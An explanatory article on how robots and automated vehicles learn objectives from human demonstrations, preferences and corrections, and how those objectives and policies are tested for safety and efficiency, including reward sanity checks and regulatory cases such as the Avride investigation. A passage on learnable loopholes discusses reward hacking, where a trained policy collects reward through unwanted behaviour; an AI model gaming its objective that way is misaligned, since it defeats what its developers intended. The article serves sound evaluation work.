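# How learned objectives for robots and automated vehicles are checked before deployment

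## How a robot learns an objective from people

A learned objective is a goal that a robot acquires from human input rather than one that an engineer wrote in advance. Robot arms, delivery robots and automated cars increasingly get their objectives this way. Before such a machine operates among people, its developers need to know whether its objective matches what those people wanted, and whether the resulting behaviour is safe and reasonably quick. The choice of tests depends a good deal on how the machine learned its objective.

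A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one merge onto a motorway or one handover of a cup. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action based on what it senses. A *reward function* gives each state or stretch of behaviour a number, and a higher number means better. Traditionally, an engineer writes the reward function and an optimiser searches for a policy that scores well on it.

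Engineers can easily write the reward by hand for an arm that moves parts from one tray to another, but it is harder for a robot or vehicle that moves among people. A huge number of merges satisfy "reach the exit and hit nothing", and the difference between a good one and a bad one is mostly a trade-off that nobody has quantified, such as how many metres of gap a second of delay is worth. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) describes how a carelessly chosen reward can produce a mobile robot that minimises travel time by cutting close to obstacles and moving aggressively near people. Most people can recognise a good merge but can't write the formula for one, so engineers collect their judgements and infer the formula from them.

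### Four kinds of human input

The oldest input is the *demonstration*, a trajectory that a person produces to show the robot what to do. The person might steer a car through a merge, drive a robot by remote control or guide its arm by hand. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that demonstrations carry a lot of information about the style and timing of a movement. Demonstrations also require skill. An arm with seven joints, for example, is awkward to operate from a keyboard.

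A *preference query* asks much less of a person, who only has to say which of two or more trajectories is better. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice with a slider to get more information from each question. A customer can then indicate *how much* better it is for the robot to carry a drink around the stove than over it. If the user is perfectly consistent, a plain choice rules out every set of priorities on one side of a line, while a slider position between the two ends leaves only the sets that lie on a line, which is a far tighter constraint.

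People can also teach a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. The robot treats this *physical correction* as evidence about what the person wants. An older approach only bends the current path to follow the push. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) instead uses the push to update the reward function, so the correction generalises. If a person pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot also moves closer to a second table, where nobody has corrected it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the idea to a series of pushes. The motion at each moment is the sum of the robot's action and the person's, and the learner looks for the one set of priorities that the whole ordered series supports.

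In an *intervention*, the person takes control from the robot for a while. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a way to train a robot from these takeovers. A display shows the supervisor where the robot is about to go, and the supervisor takes over if they see a crash coming. The method then records a preference for the human's action over the robot's, both at that moment and at the next several states on the forecast path. One takeover therefore produces many training examples, but the method assumes that the same corrective action would still be right several steps later, which can easily be wrong. A longer forecast is more likely to include the dangerous states, but it also adds more wrong labels to the data.

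### A reward as a weighted sum

All four inputs can feed the same simple model, which Bıyık and colleagues set out in a standard form. It begins with *features*, measurable quantities that summarise a trajectory. In their driving simulator these are the car's distance from the lane centre, its speed, its heading and its smallest distance to another vehicle. Write Φ(ξ) for the list of feature values along a trajectory ξ, and w for a list of weights, one per feature. The reward is the weighted sum:

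R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Learning the objective then means learning w. Wilde and colleagues note that the features usually come from a domain expert and that users may judge by slightly different features from the robot's. If passengers care about jerky braking but the feature list has no entry for jerk, the robot cannot learn a weight for jerk, however many questions it asks.

The next piece is a model of the person. People are inconsistent, so the model doesn't assume that they always pick the better option. It assumes that they pick better options more often, with a probability proportional to exp R. For two trajectories:

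P(choose A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If the two rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. As the difference grows, the person becomes almost certain to choose the option with the higher reward. Roboticists call this the Boltzmann rational model, and for pairs it is the same as the Bradley–Terry model in statistics. The reward can be multiplied by a coefficient, β, that represents how reliable the person is, with β = 0 meaning that the person answers at random.

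The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, which is a probability for every candidate w. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

A single merge illustrates the procedure. The example uses two features, the gap left to the car behind and the progress made, and two candidate sets of weights. The weights on gap and progress are (0.8, 0.2) under the cautious hypothesis and (0.2, 0.8) under the hurried one. Both hypotheses start at probability 0.5. Trajectory A leaves a large gap and scores (3, 1) on gap and progress. Trajectory B merges early, leaving a small gap, and scores (1, 3).

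| Hypothesis | R(A) | R(B) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (0.8, 0.2) | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| Hurried (0.2, 0.8) | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.23 |

If the passenger chooses A, the probability of the cautious hypothesis rises from 0.5 to about 0.77. A second choice of A raises it to about 0.92. If the passenger then chooses B, it drops back to 0.77, because each choice of B cancels one choice of A. If the designers trust the passenger less and set β to 0.1, the first choice of A raises the probability only to 0.53.

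The 0.92 is a probability relative to the two hypotheses considered, and both could be wrong. A passenger who weighs gap and progress equally gets a reward of 2 from either merge and chooses at random. One time in four, that passenger picks A twice in a row, and the robot assigns 92% probability to a hypothesis that doesn't fit. The robot makes the same error if the passenger chose A both times for another reason, such as gentler braking. Nayak and colleagues address this second problem by asking people to tag each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and training the reward model to predict the tags along with the choice.

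More answers also can't single out one reward function, because comparisons determine only the relative order of trajectories, and many reward functions give the same order. Adding ten points to both A and B, for example, leaves every predicted choice the same. The ambiguity is greater for the individual moments within a trajectory, because the same total reward can be divided among them in many ways.

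### Demonstrations first, then questions

DemPref, the method of Bıyık and colleagues, combines demonstrations with preference queries. A person first gives one or more demonstrations. The method treats each as a very noisy choice (β is 0.02 in most of the experiments) and uses them to set the starting belief over w, giving somewhat higher probability to weights under which the demonstrations score well. The robot then generates preference queries to refine that belief, updating it after every answer.

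Most of the ingenuity goes into choosing the questions. Suppose a car is learning how fast its passenger likes to merge and considers every speed from 20 to 30 mph equally likely. In theory, asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would split the range in half, but no passenger can tell the difference. Volume removal, an earlier technique, has this problem because it selects questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question by that criterion, although the answer teaches the robot nothing.

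Their replacement scores a question by its information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have in giving it. In the merge above, the robot has one bit of uncertainty about whether the passenger will pick A. A passenger of either type would have about 0.78 bits of uncertainty in choosing, so the question's information gain is roughly 0.22 bits. If the options were instead two nearly identical merges scoring (2.01, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.01), the robot would be just as unsure of the answer, but so would the passenger, and the gain would fall to almost zero. The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. Each question is assigned the minimum gain that would justify asking it, and the robot stops once no available question reaches its minimum.

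Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, under the choice model, collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. This is because the robot can choose more informative questions once it has some idea of the objective, while a demonstration is equally informative whenever it is collected.

Starting with a demonstration reduces the number of queries needed. In the driving simulator, one demonstration followed by 10 queries recovered the true weights as well as 30 queries alone. The same combination matched 35 queries in a lunar-landing game and 20 on a simulated Fetch arm. This first batch of experiments used the older volume-removal queries, so the saving comes from the demonstration. More demonstrations did not always help, and on the simulated arm three did worse than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of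 demonstrations on that task, since several poor ones concentrate the starting belief in the wrong place and the queries then have to correct it.

These savings were measured in experiments where a program with known weights answered the questions using the same formula that the learner assumed. This setup tests the algorithm fairly, but it is only a weak test of whether the formula describes how people answer. In a separate study, fifteen people rated the information-gain questions as easier than the volume-removal ones in the driving and object-tossing simulators, and they preferred the resulting trajectories. A small study with a physical Fetch arm also favoured DemPref over learning from demonstrations alone.

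### When people do not want what they demonstrate

A demonstration can mislead a robot because the person performs the task poorly or because the demonstration covers too few situations. For example, a person who shows a car how to merge in front of a few ordinary drivers has not shown it what to do when a driver is aggressive. Even when someone demonstrates competently in the right situation and the robot learns the demonstrated style perfectly, the person may still dislike how the robot behaves.

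Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track. At a later session, they rode as passengers in a simulated automated car that drove each of four traffic tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The experimenters did not tell them that their own driving was included. They also changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out jitter in the steering, because people in pilot runs had recognised their own clumsy braking.

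On average, the students preferred a driving style significantly more defensive than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which one that was. The defensiveness of the preferred style correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was their own, while perceived and actual style correlated at only 0.40.

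The exact numbers are not reliable. The gap between own and preferred style was significant on only two of the four tasks. On the task where a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, students on average preferred a style less defensive than their own, because several had left even more room than the defensive car did. One complained that their own driving left a lot of room. Twelve of the 15 students were between 18 and 24, the simulator gave no sense of motion, and with only four styles on offer, nobody could show how defensive a car they would ideally have wanted. The direction of the effect and its dependence on the situation still hold, and they are enough to show that a car can reproduce its owner's driving exactly without having the right objective.

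Preference queries can partly correct this because they ask people which ride they prefer, without having them drive. In the merge example, suppose the owner drives like trajectory B, so the demonstrations have lowered the probability of the cautious hypothesis to 0.2. If the owner, now a passenger, chooses A twice, that probability rises to about 0.73. The answers can outweigh the demonstrations, provided that the robot did not give the demonstrations too much weight to begin with and the queries covered the right situations.

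### Objectives with no reward function to read

The methods described so far all produce an explicit reward function. If the function is linear, an examiner can read its weights directly and see that gap has a weight of 0.8 and progress 0.2. Newer explicit models are harder to read. Nayak and colleagues train a neural network on 350 human comparisons to turn features into a reward, then add its output to a hand-written task reward. In their off-road navigation simulator, this raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5% over a small number of scenes. No single weight in such a network represents gap, but an examiner can still feed it trajectories and see which score higher.

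Many robots have no explicit objective. In *imitation learning*, the policy learns directly to take the action that a person took in a similar state, so the objective is only implicit in what the policy does. A well-known weakness of this approach is that the data comes mostly from situations that a competent person gets into. Once the robot makes a small error, it reaches states that the data barely covers, where its next action is likely to be worse. Cai and colleagues therefore involve people during training, so that the data includes states the robot's own mistakes lead to.

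*Direct preference optimisation* also skips the reward function, although it starts from comparisons. It adjusts the policy directly until preferred actions become more probable than rejected ones, whereas the usual method first fits a reward to people's choices and then trains a policy to maximise it. Roughly, the policy's own log-probabilities replace R in the choice model. In some versions, one can recover a kind of score after training by comparing how likely the trained policy is to take an action with how likely an earlier reference policy was. This score measures how far training promoted the action, but it doesn't show why, and nobody can read a trade-off between gap and progress from it without running the policy and watching how it behaves.

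If an automated vehicle with an explicit reward merges badly, either the reward favours the bad merge or the policy fails to do what the reward favours, and an examiner can check each possibility separately. The examiner can't do this with an implicit objective, because only the vehicle's behaviour is available to examine.

A related difficulty is that one answer can blend several judgements. A passenger may prefer a trajectory because it was safer, or because it was faster and only slightly less safe. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) describes a method, PRESA, that collects judgements of performance and safety separately. People first compare two trajectory segments and choose the one that does the task better. In another labelling session, each segment is labelled safe or unsafe, so a segment preferred for its performance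 can still be labelled unsafe. Training then makes the policy favour the better-performing segments, subject to a constraint that it also distinguishes safe segments from unsafe ones to a required standard. Whenever the policy falls short of that standard, the procedure automatically raises the weight on safety. PRESA fits neither a reward function nor a separate cost function, so its objective is also implicit.

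Gong and colleagues tested PRESA with human labels on simulated intersections and U-turns, where the car had to reach its goal as fast as possible without a collision. Evaluators who didn't know which method had produced each trajectory judged 85% of PRESA's behaviour safe, compared with 77% for a policy that learned from a single "overall, which is better?" preference and 63% for Safe RLHF, a method from language-model training that fits reward and cost models first. PRESA also did best on completing the task. The test used ten trajectories per method across three random seeds, so the lead over the single preference may amount to a handful of drives. Still, the result makes sense, and asking two clear questions instead of one muddled one requires little beyond the extra labelling.

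Making a robot meet a stricter safety standard can lower its task reward, by an amount that varies with the task. In tests with computer-generated labels, tightening PRESA's safety standard on a task where a drone flies in a circle cut the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where anything below 1 counts as safe, and reduced the task reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. On a task with a rolling ball, the safety cost fell from 1.94 to 0.09, but the reward dropped by nearly half, from 0.35 to 0.19. PRESA doesn't always get the safety cost below 1, and it averaged 1.23 over all 21 tasks in one of the three benchmark suites.

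Gong and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it is proved only for new segments that come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A policy in control of a car produces its own distribution, which is also a problem in imitation learning. The guarantee therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a policy that looks safe on the labelled data will, with high confidence, remain safe in deployment. Besides, a policy that is 85% safe in a simulator is far from safe enough to use near pedestrians.

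The labels alone can't show whether the learned objective is right, so developers check it in stages. They inspect the objective if there is one they can read, run the policy in simulation, and then test the physical machine with people present. If the results are good enough, they release it on a few roads or in a few rooms, and widen those limits as they gain experience.

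## Deciding what counts as safe and efficient

Before running any of these tests, developers have to decide what to measure. Scoring a policy with the learned reward is convenient, because the reward already assigns a number to every trajectory, but it can't reveal a fault in the reward. The policy was trained to score highly on that reward, so a high score shows only that the training worked.

Suppose the merging car has a cautious passenger but wrongly learned the hurried weights. Its policy merges early, like trajectory B, and earns a reward of 2.6, whereas the merge the passenger wanted would have earned 1.4. The car does very well by its own reward, but a tester who measures the gap in metres finds the problem on the first drive. Testers therefore have to judge the car by measures chosen independently of its learned reward.

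Developers should set the measures and passing thresholds before they see any results. With ten measures and a few plausible thresholds for each, nearly any policy looks good on some combination, and a team that has spent two years on a car will tend to find that combination without intending to deceive anyone.

### Measures of safety

The most direct measure of safety is the number of collisions, but a count alone doesn't distinguish a scraped bumper from a struck pedestrian. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) therefore reports the type and severity of every contact, however minor, that Waymo's automated cars had during the period it covers. It also includes contacts that a simulation predicted would have happened if the car's trained operator had not taken over. Leaving these out would make the car look safer than it is, because an alert operator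 prevents collisions the car would otherwise have had.

Some collisions reveal little about the policy because no car could have avoided them. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into a car's path, marks a collision as unavoidable if constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the car's recorded path could not have prevented it. With half a second's warning, 22% and 28% of the samples in its two datasets met this criterion.

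Because collisions are rare, testers also record near misses. *Time to collision* is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 20 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 20 / 5 = 4 s, meaning that they will collide in four seconds if neither changes speed. But a car that follows 2 m behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, even though it could crash if the leader braked lightly. Testers can detect this case by measuring *minimum distance*, the smallest gap at any moment of the trajectory. Minimum distance is hard to interpret on its own, since 2 m is a generous gap for a delivery robot at walking pace but dangerously small on a motorway.

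Robot arms often have to touch people. An arm that hands someone a cup may brush their fingers every time, so testers measure *contact force* and compare it with a limit for the part of the body involved. Cars must also obey traffic law, so testers count *rule violations*, such as failing to yield, even when no crash follows, because the road may just have been empty. A raw count needs careful interpretation, since it includes violations that most people would want, such as crossing a solid line to get around a parked lorry.

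### Measures of efficiency and comfort

*Progress* is how far the robot gets towards its goal, and *task time* is how long it takes to finish. Neither measures how much the robot delays other people. For a car, testers can measure *traffic held up*, the total delay to the vehicles behind it. For an arm, they can record *human idle time*, the share of a joint task that the co-worker spends waiting for the robot, which can be high even when the task time is good.

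Delay sometimes becomes a safety problem. Video from around the time of a March 2026 mass shooting in Austin shows a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near the scene, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Needless braking can also cause a rear-end crash. In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began evaluating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the case four years later because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

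Testers can measure much of *comfort* with instruments that record acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. To assess *perceived safety*, or how safe people feel, they have to ask people. Perceived safety can differ from actual safety. A robot that always stops in time can still frighten pedestrians if it stops half a metre from them, and passengers can feel at ease in a car that is about to hit something they haven't noticed. The Dutch research organisation TNO adds that people also expect fairness and politeness from a car. TNO's *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025) also points out that the importance of each expectation depends on how severe the situation is and on what local drivers prefer, so the right balance may differ between cities.

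Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) complain in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that most scenario-based testing still centres on avoiding collisions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much this focus can miss in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, on 14 driving skills in simulation. The system passed a skill if no test case for that skill ended in a collision. They also labelled each collision-free case on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative.

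The software passed six skills, mostly by being very cautious. It overreacted to a car cutting in ahead in 81% of cases, and in 71% it waited several seconds before moving after a pedestrian had cleared a crossing. It also passed the skill of responding to a car drifting into its lane from alongside, although Liu and colleagues labelled 51% of those cases aggressive in the first phase. On unprotected left turns, it was ultra-conservative in the first phase of 66% of cases but still crashed in 2.6%.

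### The freezing robot problem

Extreme caution is a familiar failure in robots that move through crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called it the "freezing robot" problem. When a scene is complicated enough, the planner (the software that chooses the robot's path) classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes pointless evasive moves, although a usable path normally exists.

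One cause is that a forecast of where someone will walk becomes less certain the further ahead it extends. Suppose a robot is planning to pass between two people who are predicted to be 3 m apart in five seconds. If each might drift sideways at up to 0.3 m/s, either could be 1.5 m from the predicted spot by then. The areas they might occupy meet in the middle, leaving no gap for the robot.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect prediction of each individual would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. When several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no opening, so the robot has to go around them. Human pedestrians get through because the others shift a little to make room. A planner that assumes people won't respond to the robot misses these paths. Trautman instead predicts the movements of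 the robot and the people jointly, so that their forecast paths bend around one another.

In 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a person driving the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that expected no help from people hit the wall while trying to get out of their way. Treating people as unresponsive made the robot more dangerous, which would surprise a developer who assumes caution has no downside.

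The figures come from a single dining hall, and relying on people to make room is risky because they may not have seen the robot. A low freezing rate could mean that the robot keeps going without yielding to people. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) sensibly reports how often the robot freezes separately from how often it succeeds and how friendly it is to pedestrians.

### Too much assertiveness

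In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company whose automated cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin from a fleet of about 200 cars. Videos show Avride's cars changing lanes into the path of other vehicles or straight into them, failing to slow for traffic ahead and striking objects that partly block the lane. NHTSA opened the investigation because this behavior "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", but it had not yet reached a finding.

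A crash count can't distinguish a car that is too assertive from one that is incompetent. Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, describes one car that hit a parked truck's door, causing a minor injury, and another that merged into a van while avoiding a truck. The second car may have had an objective that put too much weight on making progress and too little on keeping a safe gap, but a car with an excellent objective would do the same if its sensors missed the van.

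Avride replied that a trained operator was on board in every case, that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users triggered many of the events (Carrier Management, 2026). In August it recalled the software on 223 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the cars could veer or merge into the next lane without yielding or keeping an adequate margin, sometimes too suddenly for the operator to react. In April, Avride had already finished installing updates that restrict sideways manoeuvres and block lane changes when the system detects a potential conflict. The recall report gives no figure for how many safe merges the cars now pass up, so the loss of efficiency from the fix is unknown.

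Even the basic counts are unsettled. According to the recall report, NHTSA cited 21 incidents. *Government Questions Avride Crash Reports About Injuries* reports that the regulator has also begun checking whether Avride left injuries out of its crash reports, after police recorded injuries that the company had not. Such omissions would make severity measures based on those reports less reliable.

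### Choosing between two policies

Overly cautious and overly aggressive policies are hard to rank against each other. Suppose a developer tests two policies on 1,000 merges each. Policy A has no collisions and completes 62% of its merges in time. Policy B has one collision and completes 97% in time. A simple weighted sum adds one point for each timely merge and subtracts a penalty for each collision.

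| Policy | Collisions | Timely merges | Score with a penalty of 100 | Score with a penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 620 | 620 | 620 |
| B | 1 | 970 | 870 | −30 |

B wins with the smaller penalty and A wins with the larger. The ranking flips at a penalty of 350, so the winner depends on whether one collision is worse than 350 late or abandoned merges. Most people would want to know what kind of collision it was before answering. If a developer sets the penalty after the test, they are in effect deciding which one wins.

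A developer who sets a safety threshold first doesn't have to decide how much efficiency would offset a collision. The developer rejects any policy that exceeds a fixed collision rate and compares the rest on efficiency. If the limit is zero collisions in the test, only policy A passes. If the limit is one per 500 merges, both policies pass and the developer chooses B because it is more efficient. The developer also needs to set a minimum efficiency, because a car that never leaves the slip road would pass any limit on merging collisions.

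A threshold also makes the result depend on very few events. A policy with a true collision rate of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 merges without a crash, so A may be no safer than B. But the difference of 350 timely merges is far too large to be due to chance.

The developer can also report the whole trade-off, ideally by running each policy at several levels of caution and plotting collisions against timely merges. This can settle some comparisons without any weights. For example, a third policy with no collisions and 90% of merges in time would beat A outright. The plot would not settle the choice between that policy and B, but whoever decides could see what they are giving up. The most defensible approach is probably to fix a safety threshold in advance and publish the full trade-off beside it.

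### Which human to compare with

Developers and regulators often set the threshold by comparison with a human driver. The average driver is the easiest benchmark to define, because crash statistics already exist. Liu and colleagues use a Michigan figure of about one crash per 330,000 miles, and Autoware.Universe crashed about once per 330 miles in their simulated traffic. The choice of benchmark hardly matters when the gap is that large, but it matters a great deal for a car that performs about as well as people do, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A car could beat that average and still crash in situations where an attentive driver would have stopped.

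Waymo compares its cars with a model of an attentive driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the test's strictness depends on the response time Waymo assigns to this model. For example, if an obstacle appears 30 m ahead of a car that is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², a model driver who responds in 0.9 s stops with over 2 m to spare, but one who responds in 1.3 s hits the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s. An automated car that hits it at 5 m/s would fail a comparison with the first driver but do better than the second.

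Applying the standard of a *competent* driver, which sounds higher, requires a model of that driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains two "competent and careful" driver models that help to decide whether a crash was preventable. In a cut-in, one of them brakes only when the time to collision falls below 2 s. With the earlier figures of 20 m and 5 m/s, it would not brake until the gap had shrunk to 10 m. The other calculates risk on a sliding scale and can begin with gentle braking.

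Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, replayed 38 real near-crashes in which a car had cut in sharply, with each of two benchmark models in place of the human driver. The first model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed three times. The second generally braked much earlier. The three crashes are slightly unfair evidence, because the test included only cases in which the human driver had avoided a crash. The difference in timing is more informative, because an automated car that braked at a time between the two would look careful compared with the first model and late compared with the second.

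If the driver model used as a benchmark is too lenient, a car could pass despite crashes that a good driver would have prevented. A model that is too careful pushes developers towards cars that brake whenever a vehicle in the next lane drifts slightly, and *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that this makes the car less useful. The UN rules of June 2026 require performance at least equal to a competent human driver's (UN News, 2026), but they leave the choice of driver model open. A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept of a competent human driver and would not presume any single approach to be better.

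These benchmarks mostly concern safety, but efficiency needs one too. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a reference driver built from large-scale records of human driving, which would cover comfort, travel efficiency and energy use as well as safety. Policy A's 62% is hard to judge without such a reference. If human drivers complete 65% of their merges in time on the same slip road at rush hour, A is nearly as quick as they are, but if they complete 98%, A will hold up the traffic behind it.

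## Checking the learned objective before the robot runs

An examiner can find some faults in a learned objective before the robot moves, even in simulation. If the robot has an explicit reward function, the examiner can calculate the reward for a parked car, a finished trip and a crash, and check whether people would rank them the same way. The examiner can also query the robot to check its priorities, or measure how much its reward function differs from another. These checks take little time compared with weeks of training and simulation, so it makes sense to run them first.

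### Reading the reward for known faults

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. They applied the checks to 19 papers on automated driving that used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to collect more reward. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

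| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome |
| Preference orderings | A trajectory scores above another that nearly everyone thinks is better |
| Indifference points | The scores make a risk worthwhile that people would refuse |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy collects reward through behaviour nobody wanted |
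| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term in the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until a policy looked good |
| Incomplete description | The published account omits details such as the length of a time step |

Designers wrote most of these rewards by hand, but the checks also work on learned ones. Knox and colleagues point out that fully evaluating a learned reward requires knowing the true objective, which nobody has written down for driving. The checks avoid this problem by relying only on judgements that almost everyone shares, for example that a parked car is better than a crashed one.

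*Reward shaping* means rewarding the robot for behaviour that usually helps, as well as for the outcomes people want. Designers do it because a car rewarded only at its destination gets little guidance along the way as it learns. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used rewards for such heuristics and two more arguably did. Their cars gained points for staying near the lane centre, overtaking, keeping their distance or steering straight, or lost points for changing lanes. These heuristics usually help, but a car that loses points for every lane change also loses them when it moves over to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

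Some forms of shaping are safe. Suppose a car earns a point for every metre it gets closer to its exit and loses nothing for moving away. It can then collect points indefinitely by circling a roundabout. If it also loses a point for every metre it moves away, each lap adds up to zero. *Potential shaping* generalises this fix. The designer gives each state s a number h(s), and a move from s to s′ earns a bonus of γh(s′) − h(s), where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Bonuses in this form leave the best policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues examined eight shaped rewards most closely, and none of the papers those rewards came from separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

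A learned reward can fail this check because of its features. For example, the driving simulator that Bıyık and colleagues used describes a trajectory partly by the car's distance from the lane centre. Any positive weight on staying central rewards a habit of good drivers rather than an outcome, even if the robot learned that weight faithfully from people's choices.

For the second check, the examiner picks two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way and calculates their scores. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both scores for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. For example, if a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 20 for a collision, it scores 30 points by crashing after 5 km and zero by staying parked.

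The same method can expose a subtler fault in how a reward measures progress. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway to their destination, while another cancels half its trips but completes the rest. A reward that counts the share of the route covered gives both services an average score of 0.5. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes, and so would most people.

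The loophole check begins when a trained policy repeatedly does something undesirable. The examiner scores one of the policy's trajectories, edits it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and scores it again. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the fault. Researchers often call such behaviour *reward hacking*, a term that Knox and colleagues dislike because it implies the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward. The distinction matters because a better optimiser will only exploit the loophole more thoroughly.

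The reward functions in the driving papers had no blatant loopholes, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward until the policy drove acceptably. This risks fitting the reward to one learning algorithm and one set of roads. A team runs a similar risk if it keeps collecting preferences and retraining until its robot looks good in the same few scenes.

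### How many crashes the reward allows

A reward can rank a crash below parking and still put far too little weight on it. The third check measures this with an *indifference point*, the probability of success at which a risky trip scores the same, on average, as not driving. Suppose staying parked scores 0, completing a 10 km trip scores 100 and crashing halfway scores −50. Write p for the chance of completing the trip:

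0 = 100p − 50(1 − p)

The solution is p = 1/3, so a car that crashes on two trips out of three scores the same as one that stays parked. Over three trips, it covers 10 km on the completed trip and 5 km on each of the others, for a total of 20 km and two crashes, or one crash per 10 km. Any car that crashes less often than this scores better by driving than by staying parked.

To demand no more than one crash per 500,000 km, the designer has to set the crash value at about −5 million. The car must complete about 50,000 trips for each crash, and those trips earn about 5 million points. A designer who picks −50, or even −5,000, because it looks severe beside the reward of 100 for a trip has made the penalty too small by several orders of magnitude.

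The published reward functions had this problem too. Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points of the nine scorable functions with crash rates for American drivers, including a rough estimate for a drunk 16–17-year-old. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The drunk-driving estimate just multiplies the teenage crash rate by 37, but no plausible correction to it would close a 2,000-fold gap.

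Low crash penalties serve a practical purpose. A policy crashes constantly early in training, so if each crash subtracts millions of points, the learning algorithm may find that the best available policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. Both methods leave the final reward correct. The examiner should therefore check the reward used at the end of training, and whether the policy trained on it long enough for it to affect the policy's behavior.

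An examiner can calculate p for a learned reward by using it to score the same three trajectories. Adding the same number to every score leaves p unchanged, so this ambiguity in learned rewards doesn't matter here. But ordinary preference queries are a poor way to learn how bad a crash is. Under the choice model with β = 1, a person shown a parked car and a crash almost always picks the parked car, whether the crash scores −50 or −5 million, so the answers contain almost no information about which value is right. A question about risk, such as whether the person would take a trip with a 1 in 50,000 chance of a crash, would be more informative, although people find such small probabilities hard to judge.

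Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, which at least makes the trade-off visible. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to everyone involved, a reward in dollars breaks even at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. At $5 a trip, it would break even at about 23 million km, so a designer who thinks one death per 5.8 million km is too dangerous can see which number to dispute.

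### Giving the robot a driving test

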